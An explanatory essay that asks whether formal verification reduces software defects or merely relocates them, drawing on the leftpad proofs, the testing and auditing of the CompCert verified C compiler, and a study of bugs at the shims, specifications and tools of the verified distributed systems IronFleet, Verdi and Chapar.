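# Does formal verification reduce software defects or only move them?

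## What a proof covers, and what it would mean for defects to move

Formal verification proves mathematically that a computer program meets its specification, a statement of what the program must do. An engineer writes the specification in a formal language, then constructs a proof that the program, or a model of it, satisfies the specification. A machine checks the proof. Teams have verified compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and distributed systems. Others later found bugs in several of those systems, mostly in the parts that the proof did not cover. Some observers conclude from this record that proof reduces the number of defects in software, while others conclude that it mainly moves them.

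### One small program and its proof

The function leftpad adds characters to the left of a text until the text reaches a given width. It is about as small as a useful program gets, and Wayne, in *Let's Prove Leftpad*, describes a collection of proofs of it in different proof systems. In the language Python it fits on two lines:

```
def leftpad(c, n, s):
    return c * max(n - len(s), 0) + s
```

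A left-padding function takes a padding character c, a width n and a text s. Given "!", 5 and "foo", it returns "!!foo". Its specification requires the output to have length max(n, len(s)), end with s, and contain only c before s. This describes the result but not how to compute it.

For the proof, let k = max(n − len(s), 0) be the number of padding characters, so the output has length k + len(s). If n is greater than len(s), then k = n − len(s) and the length is n. Otherwise k = 0 and the length is len(s). In both cases the length is the larger of n and len(s). The other two clauses follow from the order in which the program joins the pieces. A proof checker is a program that takes such an argument in formal notation and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

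The advantage of a proof over testing is that it covers every input. Wayne contrives an addition function that is wrong for exactly one pair of numbers, 12976 and 14867. With randomly chosen 16-bit inputs, it would take about 500 million tests to have a one in ten chance of hitting that pair. A proof has to cover the branch of the code that handles the pair, and it fails because that branch returns x − y instead of x + y.

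But the leftpad proof depends on `len`. In *Breaking provably correct Leftpad*, Plant tried the collected versions on a few ordinary pieces of text and got output he did not want because of Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's scripts. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an issue of Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of a Hebrew letter with vowel and accent marks. The letter takes up one place on the screen, but the program counts each mark separately, so the version in Lean (a programming language with its own proof checker) adds too few dashes. The proof is valid, but it shows that the length is right under one definition of length, whereas a user wants columns that line up. That stronger property is hard to prove because the core Unicode specification runs to 1,243 pages, and hard even to state because alignment also depends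 on fonts.

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold of the running system. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, count the specification, the verification tools and the whole runtime infrastructure as part of it. For leftpad that comes to:

- the specification, including the meaning of `len`;
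- the proof checker and the way someone ran it (most provers have a command for accepting a statement without proof, and an engineer can leave one in by mistake);
- the compiler and the build scripts;
- the libraries and the runtime, which find memory for the string;
- the operating system and the hardware.

The runtime can contain defects. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, 2026) reports a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, found by fuzzing, which here meant running a verified program on many automatically generated inputs.

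A real system also needs code that connects the verified core to the network, the disk or the operating system. This code is called the shim, and it is usually small and unverified. For leftpad, the shim would be the lines that read the text from a keyboard and print the result. The verification boundary separates code that has a checked proof from code that people trust without one. Most of the dispute is about what happens in the code without a proof.

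### Two theses

The reduction thesis holds that proof lowers the total number of defects. The best argument for it is that verified code needs more than one error to fail. In ordinary code, a single error is enough. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can fail on a verified property only if there is an error in the code and another in the specification or the verifier that hides it. If someone had typed n − len(s) + 1 in leftpad, for example, the code would no longer satisfy the length clause. The error would go undetected only if the specification had the same off-by-one mistake or the checker had a fault at that very point.

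According to the relocation thesis, defects removed from a program turn up somewhere else. People write specifications, lemmas and proof tools, and they make mistakes in those as they do in programs. A contributor to *Formal Verification*, a 2016 thread on a cryptography mailing list, wrote, "The specification is also code and may also contain bugs." In its strict form, the thesis is that the total number of defects stays the same. Few people would deny the milder claim that some of the removed defects come back in another place, so the disagreement there is only about how many.

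Both theses date back to an older debate. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, held that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading it, retelling it and using it, and that nobody would ever treat the long, dull verification of a program that way. They added that requirements are informal and programs formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. They also disputed the independence that the coincidence argument relies on. In real projects, programmers change the program with the specification in view and change the specification after seeing the program fail, so the two no longer check each other. Leftpad is a small example, because its code and specification both use `len` and share the same misjudgment about width. The objection weakens the redundancy argument but doesn't overturn it, because the off-by-one error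 would still have been found.

Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that an algorithm can be proved correct because it is a logical structure, but that no deduction can guarantee how a program will behave on a physical machine, because running it is a causal process. Ten researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) that he had attacked a straw man, since their field had never aimed at an absolute guarantee about physical hardware. Fetzer answered that he had found this aim in the writings of Hoare and Dijkstra, two founders of the subject. Barwise (1989) eased the dispute somewhat in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* by arguing that the gap Fetzer described separates every mathematical model from the thing it models, including bridges and planets, and that the models of programs and computers are better than most.

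None of this was about defect counts, because in 1979, by the account of De Millo and colleagues, there was no verified working system in which to count them. Their prediction that no real program would ever pass a verifier has since proved wrong. Lamport, a computer scientist who answered them at the time, later wrote in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* that they had made excellent observations and drawn some wrong conclusions, which seems about right. Lipton was still raising one of those observations forty years later, when he asked in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) who proves that the specification is correct.

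### Surviving, introduced and neglected defects

Suppose a team verifies the core of a program and a tester later finds a defect outside it. Whether the defect "moved" there depends on what would have happened without the proof.

A defect in a verified program may be a surviving defect, one that would have been there without the proof. If the code that reads leftpad's input cuts off every line at 256 characters, a proof about padding didn't cause that defect and couldn't have prevented it. The Unicode problem is also a surviving defect, since an unverified leftpad that counts characters the same way prints the same wrong number of dashes. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes on the work of Fonseca and colleagues, says that larger unverified systems probably have bugs in their connecting code too.

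An introduced defect exists only because someone did the verification. For example, an engineer might make the proof easier by rewriting leftpad so that it calls itself once for each padding character. The new version would satisfy all three clauses but crash on very wide paddings, because each call uses some memory and the proof doesn't cover memory use. Errors in specifications, lemmas and proof tools are also introduced defects.

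A neglected defect is a defect in unverified code that the team would have found if the proof had not drawn testing or attention away. De Millo and colleagues called the mechanism the "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a structure is provably right remove the safeguards they had built in out of caution. Their example was Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs. Its designers made no special provision for handling runtime errors, on the grounds that verified programs should not have any. The example shows that designers can be tempted to leave out safeguards, but not how many defects result. Neglected defects are the hardest kind to establish, since one would have to know which tests the team would otherwise have run.

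Only introduced and neglected defects support the claim that verification moves defects. A surviving defect stayed where it was, and if it looks more prominent after the proof, that is because the defects around it have been removed.

### Defects in the product and defects in the evidence

Some introduced defects never affect a user. Suppose the specification of leftpad had only its first clause, the one about length. The two-line program above would satisfy it and still work correctly, but a program that discards the text and returns only padding of the right length would satisfy it too. The weak specification does no immediate harm, but someone could later break the function while editing it, and the checker might still accept the result. This is an evidence defect, which weakens the guarantee even though the running program may behave correctly.

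In a University of Waterloo thesis, Ji calls the wider problem false assurance and describes a tool that tests for it by altering the code and checking whether the altered version still meets the specification. If it does, the specification may have a gap. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs when they examined three distributed systems. Five were in specifications or verification tools, and none of those five made a server crash or return a wrong answer.

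The way evidence defects are counted can bias the comparison. An unverified program has no proof that could be flawed, so adding evidence defects to the verified program's total means counting two categories of defect for that program and only one, crashes and wrong answers, for the unverified program. (Unverified programs do have poor test suites, but people rarely count a missing test as a bug.) Evidence defects should be counted separately when the question is whether software fails less often, but they matter most when the question is how far to trust a proof.

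### A hundred defects

Suppose a program has 100 known defects, 60 in its core and 40 outside it. A team verifies the core and removes all 60 defects there, but the work introduces 5 new ones, so 45 remain. The last row of the table shows the case where the work introduces 60 new defects instead of 5.

| | In the core | Outside | Total | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proof | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
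| After, with 5 new defects | 0 | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| After, with 60 new defects | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

With 5 new defects the total falls by 55%, and with 60 it does not fall at all. In both cases the share of defects outside the core rises from 40% to 100%, because once the core is clean every remaining defect is outside it, however many there are. So finding all of a verified system's bugs outside the proof fits either thesis equally well, though people often offer it as evidence of relocation.

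A more useful measure is the number of new defects, both introduced and neglected, divided by the number the proof removed. Here it is 5 out of 60, or about 8%. At zero, the proof has only removed defects. At 100%, it has only moved them, and above 100% the program has more defects than it would have had without the proof. Evidence defects change the results slightly. If 3 of the 5 introduced defects were flaws in the specification that had no effect on the running program, users would face 42 defects, and the fall would be 58%.

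### Evidence that would tell the theses apart

The example assumes a complete list of defects, which nobody has. The number of known defects depends on how many there are and on how hard somebody looked. Suppose a casual search before the proof finds a fifth of the 100 defects, and a closer search afterwards finds two fifths of the 45. The known total falls from 20 to 18, a drop of a tenth, while the true total falls by more than half.

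A fair test would therefore start with defect counts from before and after the proof, made with the same methods. It would also need equal search effort inside and outside the verified code, because finding no defects in that code means little if everyone trusted the proof and looked elsewhere. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on their study, searched specifically for errors in the verified protocols, and found none. There could still be some, according to MIT's notes.

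The remaining requirement is a comparable unverified system. Such a system is needed because programs change for many reasons during verification, and a system verified from the start has no earlier defect count to compare against. Good counterparts are scarce. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled bug reports from four unverified distributed systems but declined to compare the totals, because those systems were mature products with large teams, many features and many users, while the verified ones were research prototypes, and the bugs in the two groups had been found by different methods. Compilers allow a closer match because researchers can test them all on the same random programs. The one earlier study of a verified implementation that Fonseca and colleagues knew of did this with 11 compilers, including the verified C compiler CompCert.

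## CompCert: a verified C compiler under random testing

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. If the compiler makes a mistake, a correct program can give wrong answers, and nothing in its source code will show why. CompCert, a C compiler intended for critical embedded software, comes with a machine-checked proof, and its website describes it as proved to be "exempt from miscompilation issues". Its developers wrote most of it in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. In March 2026 the project announced the compiler's qualification for an onboard computer of ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

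### What the proof covers

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states the theorem with two conditions. If CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program runs without undefined behavior, then the assembly code has the same observable behavior as the source. Undefined behavior is anything for which the C standard sets no requirements, such as reading past the end of an array. Observable behavior is whether the program finishes and what it exchanges with the outside world.

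Write P ⇓ B when program P can show behavior B. For a source program S without undefined behavior, and its compiled form T, the theorem is:

T ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B, for every behavior B.

The implication goes only one way because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. The source program S may therefore have several permitted behaviors, and the compiled program T needs to show only one. A compiler that crashes on a correct program does not violate the theorem, since it produces no T, although users would still call the crash a bug.

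The proof also covers only part of the path from source text to finished program. Barany, a researcher at the French institute Inria, says it covers the steps from Clight, a simplified form of C, to a data structure that represents assembly instructions. In version 1.6, from January 2010, unverified code did the rest. It parsed the source text, worked out the type of each expression and inserted the conversions that C performs implicitly. After the verified steps, it expanded some compound instructions into simpler ones and printed the assembly code as text. An assembler and a linker from another toolchain, such as GCC, then produced the finished program.

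### How Csmith tests a compiler

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a 40,000-line tool that writes random C programs. Since the right output of a random program isn't known in advance, a script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares what they print. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from its global variables. If the version from one compiler prints a different number from the others, that compiler is probably at fault. This method would miss an error that all the compilers share, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

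The vote means something only if the program has a single correct output. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, where the compiler may choose among several results. One instance of either could make two correct compilers disagree. Csmith therefore builds each program in small steps:

1. It picks a construct at random, such as a loop or an assignment, from a grammar of C.
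2. It picks the variables, functions and types that the construct needs, or creates new ones.
3. It works out where each pointer may point and which variables the new code may read or change.
4. It discards the new code if this analysis finds a hazard, and otherwise adds it to the program.

Csmith throws away the expression `p + func()` if `func` might change `p`, because the result would depend on which part the compiler evaluates first. For some hazards it adds run-time checks, such as a wrapper around an addition that might overflow.

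The analysis in step 3 had its own bugs. In *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers*, Yang (2014) recalls numerous errors in the pointer analysis, some of which led to false bug reports. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that researchers later used Csmith to test Frama-C, a platform for analyzing C programs, and found fifty bugs in it. Frama-C also exposed Csmith programs that did have undefined behavior. When compilers disagree, somebody therefore still has to check by hand whether a compiler is at fault.

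### The bugs in CompCert

Over three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers: five open-source ones, five commercial ones and CompCert. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. The counts can't be used to rank the compilers, because the team spent most of its effort on GCC and LLVM, whose developers responded to reports, and moved on from each commercial compiler after finding a few bugs. It still found wrong-code bugs in every commercial compiler within a few hours. Yang later counted 461 bugs reported by July 2012, over 96% of them in GCC and LLVM.

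CompCert produced wrong code too. The first case was this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

In C, `1 && x` is a signed integer equal to 0 or 1. Since −1 is smaller than both, the function, which compares −1 with `1 && x`, should return 1 for every x. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors generated code that returned 0, and it gave no warning. An unsigned comparison would give that result, because −1 read as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,295. Yang and colleagues found five more bugs like this one, and all six were in the unverified front end, which reads the source code.

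These six are most likely surviving defects. Every C compiler has to work out which comparisons are signed, and compilers other than CompCert also get it wrong. The same paper opens with a version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, that compiled a comparison of two single-byte numbers so that 1 came out greater than 255.

Two other bugs involved the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which is part of the specification for the code generator. When a function starts, one instruction reserves memory for its local variables. The instruction's 16-bit field for the amount holds values from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert generated −44,432. The model omitted this limit, so the proof still succeeded.

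The developers had left the limit out on purpose. In CompCert's *Library Asm*, which documents the PowerPC model, they explain that they do not try to capture 16-bit restrictions because the assembler will report any value that is too large. The assembler did so, and users got a failed compilation instead of a wrong program. A later version of the file, CompCert's *Module Asm*, has the same note. The omission is safe only as long as the assembler checks these values. If the assembler had silently dropped the extra bits, the result would have been wrong code despite a valid proof.

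Csmith also triggered a handful of crashes in CompCert, which fall outside the theorem.

### The missing middle-end bugs

The middle end of a compiler transforms and optimizes the program after the front end has read it. Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing (equivalent to one processor running for six years), they could find no wrong code in the version of CompCert then under development.

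Finding nothing is informative here because Csmith's developers built it to find middle-end bugs. All its programs get through the parser and the type checker. The developers tuned 80 probabilities by hand to get a realistic mix of loops, arithmetic and pointers, and they left out variety in the source text that the front end would strip away. Unverified compilers also often fail in their optimizers. *A Survey of Modern Compiler Fuzzing* (Ma, 2023) summarizes a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that optimization was the second most bug-prone component of GCC and LLVM, after the C++ front end. So the testers looked hardest in the part that CompCert's developers had proved correct. This meets the requirement of equal search effort better than most evidence about verified software.

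CompCert's modest optimizer probably explains part of the difference in bugs, since a simpler optimizer has fewer places for mistakes. By the project's own figures, code compiled with CompCert runs at about 90% of the speed of code compiled with GCC 4 at its first optimization level. But the simpler optimizer is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because Yang and colleagues also found wrong-code bugs that appear with optimization switched off, two in GCC and nine in LLVM.

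The result does not cover features that Csmith could not generate, which in 2011 were mainly strings, heap allocation (memory that a program requests while running), floating-point numbers, unions, recursion and function pointers. CompCert also lacked a full formalization and proof of floating-point arithmetic until version 1.11, in July 2012. Yang later added unions to Csmith. Even for the features Csmith covered, a search that finds nothing limits how common wrong code can be but does not show that there is none.

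The six front-end bugs show that random testing has made CompCert produce wrong code, though people sometimes claim that no fuzzer ever has. That claim probably comes from repeating a sentence by Yang and colleagues without its date, which turns it into a claim about every version. They wrote that "as of early 2011" the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong code. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, quotes the sentence with its date on its page *Formally verified compilation*.

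Monniaux and Boulmé report that a fuzzer later found wrong code in CompCert-KVX too, a fork of CompCert for a Kalray processor. The proved part correctly chose the instruction "nand", but the unverified printer wrote "and". The claim therefore holds only for the proved part, where fuzzers have not found wrong code.

### Extending the proof into the front end

Yang and colleagues write that, partly because of their bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part of the front end to cover C's integer promotions and other implicit conversions. These are the rules behind the signed comparison that went wrong. According to the CompCert release history, later versions extended the verified part further. Version 2.3 added a verified parser in 2014, and version 2.5 added a verified type checker in 2015. In 2021, version 3.10 replaced an unverified emulation of bit fields, which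 pack several small values into one machine word, with a verified implementation.

If verification only moved defects, each extension should have introduced about as many as it removed. Support for bit fields did introduce one. To write a bit field, the compiled program shifts and masks the whole word that contains it. If the rest of the word has no value yet, CompCert's formal semantics treats the entire result as undefined, including the bits just written. The theorem therefore does not cover some correct C programs. A later change to the compiler could replace the undefined value with an arbitrary one, and the proof would still pass. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no compiler phase that does this, and they knew of no other such problem in that version's semantics. So far, the defect has weakened the guarantee without harming any known program.

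Some of the front end is still unverified, including the preprocessor, the step that works out which names refer to types, and the elaboration pass, which simplifies the program and annotates it with types.

### Later testing and the 2022 audit

*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports that intensive fuzzing with Csmith and a newer method, equivalence modulo inputs, had found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert. Equivalence modulo inputs, published in 2014, takes an existing program and changes code that does not run on a particular input. It then compiles the old and new versions and checks that both print the same output for that input. The developers of CompCert-KVX have added Csmith and a newer generator, YarpGen, to their regular test suite.

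Fuzzing finds only the bugs that its test programs trigger. Monniaux and Boulmé instead examined everything that must be correct for CompCert's theorem to hold for the running program, in the official releases and two forks. The table lists some of the defects they describe.

| Defect | Where it was | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `sizeof` referred to the wrong variable, so an array got 3 bytes and not 4 | Elaboration | Wrong code |
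| Operands of some multiply-and-add instructions printed in the wrong order | Printer | Wrong code |
| Memory copy used a faulty test for whether two registers were the same, on four processor families | Expansion of compound instructions | Wrong code |
| Memory copy used invalid offsets on 64-bit ARM | Expansion of compound instructions | Assembler rejected the code |
| Some registers listed as untouched when an instruction overwrites them | Processor model | None at the time |

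None of the problems they found was in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands compound instructions and prints them. Some of these bugs survived for a long time because few programs trigger them. For example, CompCert uses the misprinted multiply-and-add instructions only when the programmer asks for them by name. These instructions also work on floating-point numbers, which Csmith did not generate in 2011.

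Monniaux and Boulmé add that the number of bugs found in CompCert releases is many orders of magnitude below the number in ordinary compilers. They cite a study of GCC and LLVM that, by Ma's summary, covered about 50,000 bugs. The raw counts do differ that much, but they are weak evidence of how much the proof contributed, because GCC and LLVM handle more languages than CompCert, including C++, and have millions of users who can report problems. The comparison on shared random programs is better evidence, even though it involves far fewer bugs.

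The errors in the register lists, shown in the last row of the table, are an example of an evidence defect. A compound instruction may overwrite extra registers that it uses as scratch space. The processor model must list those registers so that the compiler doesn't keep a needed value in one of them. The lists for three processor families had errors, but these could not lead to wrong code because the compiler did not use the affected registers for lasting data.

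Suppose a developer had added a common optimization that keeps the return address in its register, instead of saving it to memory, in functions that call no other function. On 64-bit ARM or RISC-V, some compound instructions would have overwritten the address, and the function would have returned to the wrong place, even though every proof still passed. Ordinary compilers need such lists too and are open to the same mistake, but a developer with a passing proof has more reason to believe that the change is safe.

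Two other evidence defects were possible only because there was a formal model. CompCert's *Release 3.5, 2019-02-27* (2019) describes one mistake in the PowerPC model, about how the processor interprets register 0 in some memory accesses, and one in the x86 model, about a flag that floating-point comparisons set. In both cases the generated code was correct but, according to the release notes, "was proved correct against the wrong specification".

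Monniaux and Boulmé also looked for bugs in the proof tools. Critical bugs are found in Coq about once a year on average. For one to affect CompCert, a developer would have to trigger it by accident, notice nothing odd, and so let through a wrong optimization that testing also missed. They consider this highly unlikely. They found no CompCert bugs that came from Coq's checker, the extractor (which turns Coq code into an executable program), or the axioms that connect the verified code to unverified helper routines.

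Monniaux and Boulmé see a mismatch between these results and where researchers put their effort. Academic researchers give a lot of attention to eliminating the extractor and the axioms, while nobody had systematically tested the instruction printer. This is the nearest thing in CompCert's record to a neglected defect. The evidence that verification led to the neglect is incomplete, because tedious printing code might also have gone untested in an unverified compiler of the same size. A clearer drawback of the verification is that for compound instructions the developers must keep two files in agreement, the Coq specification and the unverified code that expands them. Monniaux and Boulmé list this difficulty among the causes of the bugs. They suggest splitting each compound instruction into simpler variants so that verified code can choose among them, and testing every variant.

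### Have the proved passes ever produced wrong code?

No known wrong-code bug in CompCert up to version 3.17, from February 2026, has been traced to a proved pass. The release notes for that version list several fixes in the unverified front end, including errors in evaluating constants at compile time. One fix concerns the `switch` statement, which compares a value with a list of cases. Elaboration had failed to convert the cases to the type of the value. The notes don't mention a program that went wrong, but an unconverted case could send a program down the wrong branch. Csmith found the same sort of error in version 1.6, where a missed type conversion in unverified code affected a signed comparison.

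Limits on operand size have also continued to cause problems. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 17.10* (2017) mentions an overflow in ARM addresses when a function reserves a lot of memory, much like the PowerPC bug. It also lists a failed internal check in register allocation, and AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) lists one in spilling, the step that moves values to memory when registers run out. A failed internal check stops the compiler, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. The processor models have also needed further correction. In 2022 the developers fixed how the RISC-V model converts "not a number" values between two floating-point formats, according to the CompCert notes for version 3.11.

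The proved passes have come closest to producing wrong code on programs with undefined behavior, which the theorem does not cover. According to CompCert's 2015 notes on version 2.6, the developers made the alias analysis, which works out whether two pointers can refer to the same memory, more cautious about pointer operations that are formally undefined. CompCert's *Release 3.2, 2018-01-15* (2018) describes a similar change for comparisons between the address of a variable and a fixed number. CompCert's semantics leaves such comparisons undefined, but programmers sometimes use them in low-level code. If an optimization broke such a program, its author would report wrong code even though the proof was still valid.

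## IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar and FSCQ: bugs at the edge of verified systems

Correct behavior depends much more on the shim in a distributed system than in a compiler. A compiler reads one file and writes another, but a distributed system, in which several computers work together over a network, has to cope with messages that arrive late, twice or not at all, and with computers that crash halfway through a task. Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, 11 of them in shims.

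### What the developers proved

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar keep copies of the same data on several servers, called replicas, so that the service keeps working when one server fails. To keep the copies in agreement, the servers follow a published protocol, which programmers often implement incorrectly. IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, uses a protocol called MultiPaxos. *Verdi* (Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, 2015) presents a framework for building verified distributed systems, whose main application is a server for another protocol, Raft. Both systems aim for linearizability, which means that clients get the answers they would get from a single server handling one request at a time.

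Chapar, from MIT, is a key-value store, a simple database that stores each value under a name. It provides a weaker guarantee, called causal consistency. If Alice uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, anyone who can read the message can also see the photo. Chapar's developers proved this guarantee for two storage algorithms. They also wrote a model checker, which explores the possible runs of a program, to test programs that use the store.

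IronFleet proves both safety and liveness, while Verdi and Chapar prove only safety. Safety means that the system never does anything wrong, such as giving two clients contradictory answers. Liveness means that it eventually does something useful, such as replying. A Verdi server that crashes and never replies therefore has not violated its safety theorem.

The systems also differ in where verified code ends and unverified code begins. IronFleet's proof goes down to the bytes of the packets a server sends, and it holds even if the network drops, reorders or duplicates them. In Verdi and Chapar, Coq translates the verified code into OCaml, and a handwritten OCaml shim handles sockets and, in Verdi, files.

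### How Fonseca and colleagues searched

The researchers read the code and specifications, worked out what each system relied on, and tried to make it fail. They built a fuzzer that sits between the server and the operating system. It produces behavior that the operating system permits but programmers may not expect, such as delivering a packet twice, cutting a disk write short or reporting an error for no reason. When the researchers found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked all three for bugs that others had found in unverified systems, including an unverified implementation of Raft.

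Much of this work, which took more than eight months, was a search for protocol bugs, meaning mistakes in implementing MultiPaxos, Raft or the causal-consistency algorithms. Xi Wang, one of the study's four authors, had also worked on Verdi, but this doesn't seem to have made the search less rigorous, since half of the bugs were in Verdi.

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that bugs cluster in the few hundred lines where verified code meets everything else. That is probably right, but the concentration partly reflects where they searched, since they did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the proof tools.

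### Sixteen bugs and where they were

| | Verdi | Chapar | IronFleet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Specification | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each shim bug, the verified code relied on something that the shim or its surroundings did not provide.

| System | What the code relied on | What happened when it failed |
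|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read from a socket returns a whole request | Server crashed |
| Verdi | Clients never send spaces or line breaks inside an argument | Client could slip in extra commands |
| Verdi | Every entry in the log on disk is complete | Server crashed each time it restarted |
| Verdi | No crash happens while the server replaces a snapshot | Data lost |
| Verdi | A snapshot file that won't open does not exist | Server restarted without its old data |
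| Verdi | Incoming packets fit in a small buffer | Server crashed |
| Verdi | Outgoing packets can be any size | Server stopped answering clients |
| Verdi | The stack, a region of working memory, never runs out | Server crashed |
| Chapar | The network never duplicates a packet | Old values overwrote newer ones |
| Chapar | The network never loses a packet | Clients missed updates |
| Chapar | A failed send leaves nothing behind in a library's buffer | Servers stored corrupted data |

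Verdi has the most shim bugs, partly because it is the only one of the three systems that saves its state to disk and recovers after a crash. Three of its bugs were in that recovery code.

IronFleet has no shim bugs and the fewest unverified components of the three systems. Its developers had proved that every message fits into a single packet, which rules out the kind of size error found in both of the other systems. They had also proved that the server copes with lost and duplicated packets, which Chapar's server did not. CompCert's developers saw a similar result when they extended their proof into the front end. Three systems are too few to settle much, but the comparison suggests that verifying more of the system removes shim bugs.

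Verdi's stack overflow qualifies the count of zero bugs in verified protocols. When a replica comes back online, the leading server lists the log entries that the replica missed. The function that builds this list calls itself once per entry, like the recursive version of leftpad, and uses more of the stack each time. With more than 500,000 missing entries, the leader ran out of stack space and crashed. The returning replica could then crash the next leader in the same way, and eventually the entire service.

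Coq had generated this function from verified code. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the shim's runtime because the proof did not cover memory use. This is reasonable, since the function never returned a wrong list. But their finding then concerns the logic of the protocols, and code generated from a verified source still crashed a server.

### The socket read that returned half a request

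Verdi's clients send requests over TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable connections. TCP delivers bytes in order but does not keep messages together. If a client sends a 60-byte request, the server's first read may return 40 bytes and its second the other 20.

The shim made one read and treated the result as a complete request. When only part of a request had arrived, decoding threw an exception and the server crashed. To fix this, the shim has to buffer bytes until the request is complete.

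The proof could not have caught the mistake, because the shim turns bytes into requests and Verdi's verified code starts from a complete request. The bug is also easy to miss in casual testing, since a short request on a fast local network usually arrives in one piece.

Another bug in the same part of the code could do more damage. The shim used spaces and line breaks to separate commands and arguments, but did not check whether the client's own text contained any. If a client requested the value of a key whose name contained a line break followed by a second command, the server would carry out both commands and send two replies where the client expected one. Because the client matched replies to requests by order, every later reply was off by one. In the researchers' test, a request for `key1` returned the value of `key2`. To the client, the linearizable store had returned a wrong answer,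 although the verified code had correctly handled every command it received.

### The specification that allowed duplicates

Suppose a client asks an IronFleet server to add 1 to a counter, and the reply gets lost. The client can't tell whether the server received the request, so it sends the request again. If the server carries out both copies, the counter goes up by 2. Systems usually prevent this by numbering each client's requests and ignoring any request whose number they have already handled. Programmers call the resulting guarantee exactly-once semantics.

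IronFleet's server ignored duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server so that it no longer detected duplicates, and it still passed verification. They then combined IronFleet's specification with that of a small counter program and proved a machine-checked lemma that the counter could reach any value after a single operation.

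They also wrote a tool that looks for such gaps automatically by disabling randomly chosen pieces of code and rerunning the verifier, much like the tool in Ji's thesis. On three functions involved in duplicate detection, it needed averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that switched off the detection and still verified. The search therefore becomes slow unless a developer specifies which code to search.

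IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification leaves out exactly-once semantics. They had already known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. In their view, linearizability does not include exactly-once semantics, and the program running on top of IronFleet could filter out duplicates itself. After the report, they added a comment to the source code noting the omission.

Fonseca and colleagues still count the omission as a bug because applications generally expect this guarantee from such a library. They add that it was not obvious to them at first, even though they were reading the specification closely. The server handled duplicates correctly throughout, but an application developer might have read "linearizable" and assumed more than the proof guaranteed. The new comment helps with that. However, someone editing the server could still accidentally remove the duplicate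 detection, and the verifier would accept the result.

The other specification bug, which nobody disputed, was in a sample client that came with Chapar. The client was based on the example of Alice's photo and was meant to check that anyone who sees the post also sees the photo. After confirming that the post was there, it should have tested whether the photo was missing, but it tested the post again, so the check could never fail. Chapar's developers agreed to make a one-word correction.

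### The build tool that took a crash for success

IronFleet's developers wrote their code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny relies on another program, Boogie, which relies on an automatic prover, Z3. A build tool called NuBuild runs Dafny on each source file, reads Dafny's printed output and builds the program if there are no errors.

The fault was in how NuBuild read Dafny's output. If the prover, Z3, crashed, Dafny printed its usual summary, with the number of errors Z3 had found, and then a message that the prover had died. If Z3 crashed before finding any errors, the summary gave the number as zero. NuBuild looked for the summary first, found zero errors, stopped reading, and treated the file as verified. When this happened, it would accept any program, even one that asserted something plainly false.

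The prover, Z3, crashed at startup because the IronFleet distribution mistakenly packaged a 64-bit version of it with 32-bit libraries. NuBuild gave no warning and still produced a working program in about the usual time. Even with the right libraries, the same fault could have recurred whenever Z3 ran out of memory. When NuBuild spreads the work over many machines, a few files might go unchecked while the rest are checked properly.

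Both repairs were easy. The developers replaced the libraries and accepted a patch that makes NuBuild look for the crash message first.

Boogie had a related bug, which its developers also fixed. If a user on Linux or macOS interrupted verification, Dafny reported that it had found no errors, although in this case it did not build a program. The three tool bugs were in a build script, a package and the handling of an interruption, not in the part of the software that reasons about proofs.

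A developer who uses ordinary tests can make the same kind of mistake, for example by writing a script that reports success when the test program fails to start. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing a verifier by giving it a program that should fail verification and checking that it does. They found the NuBuild and library bugs this way.

### Which bugs did verification introduce?

The five specification and tool bugs did not affect the running servers. They are both introduced defects and evidence defects. Fonseca and colleagues found no error in IronFleet's protocol code that the tool bugs had hidden.

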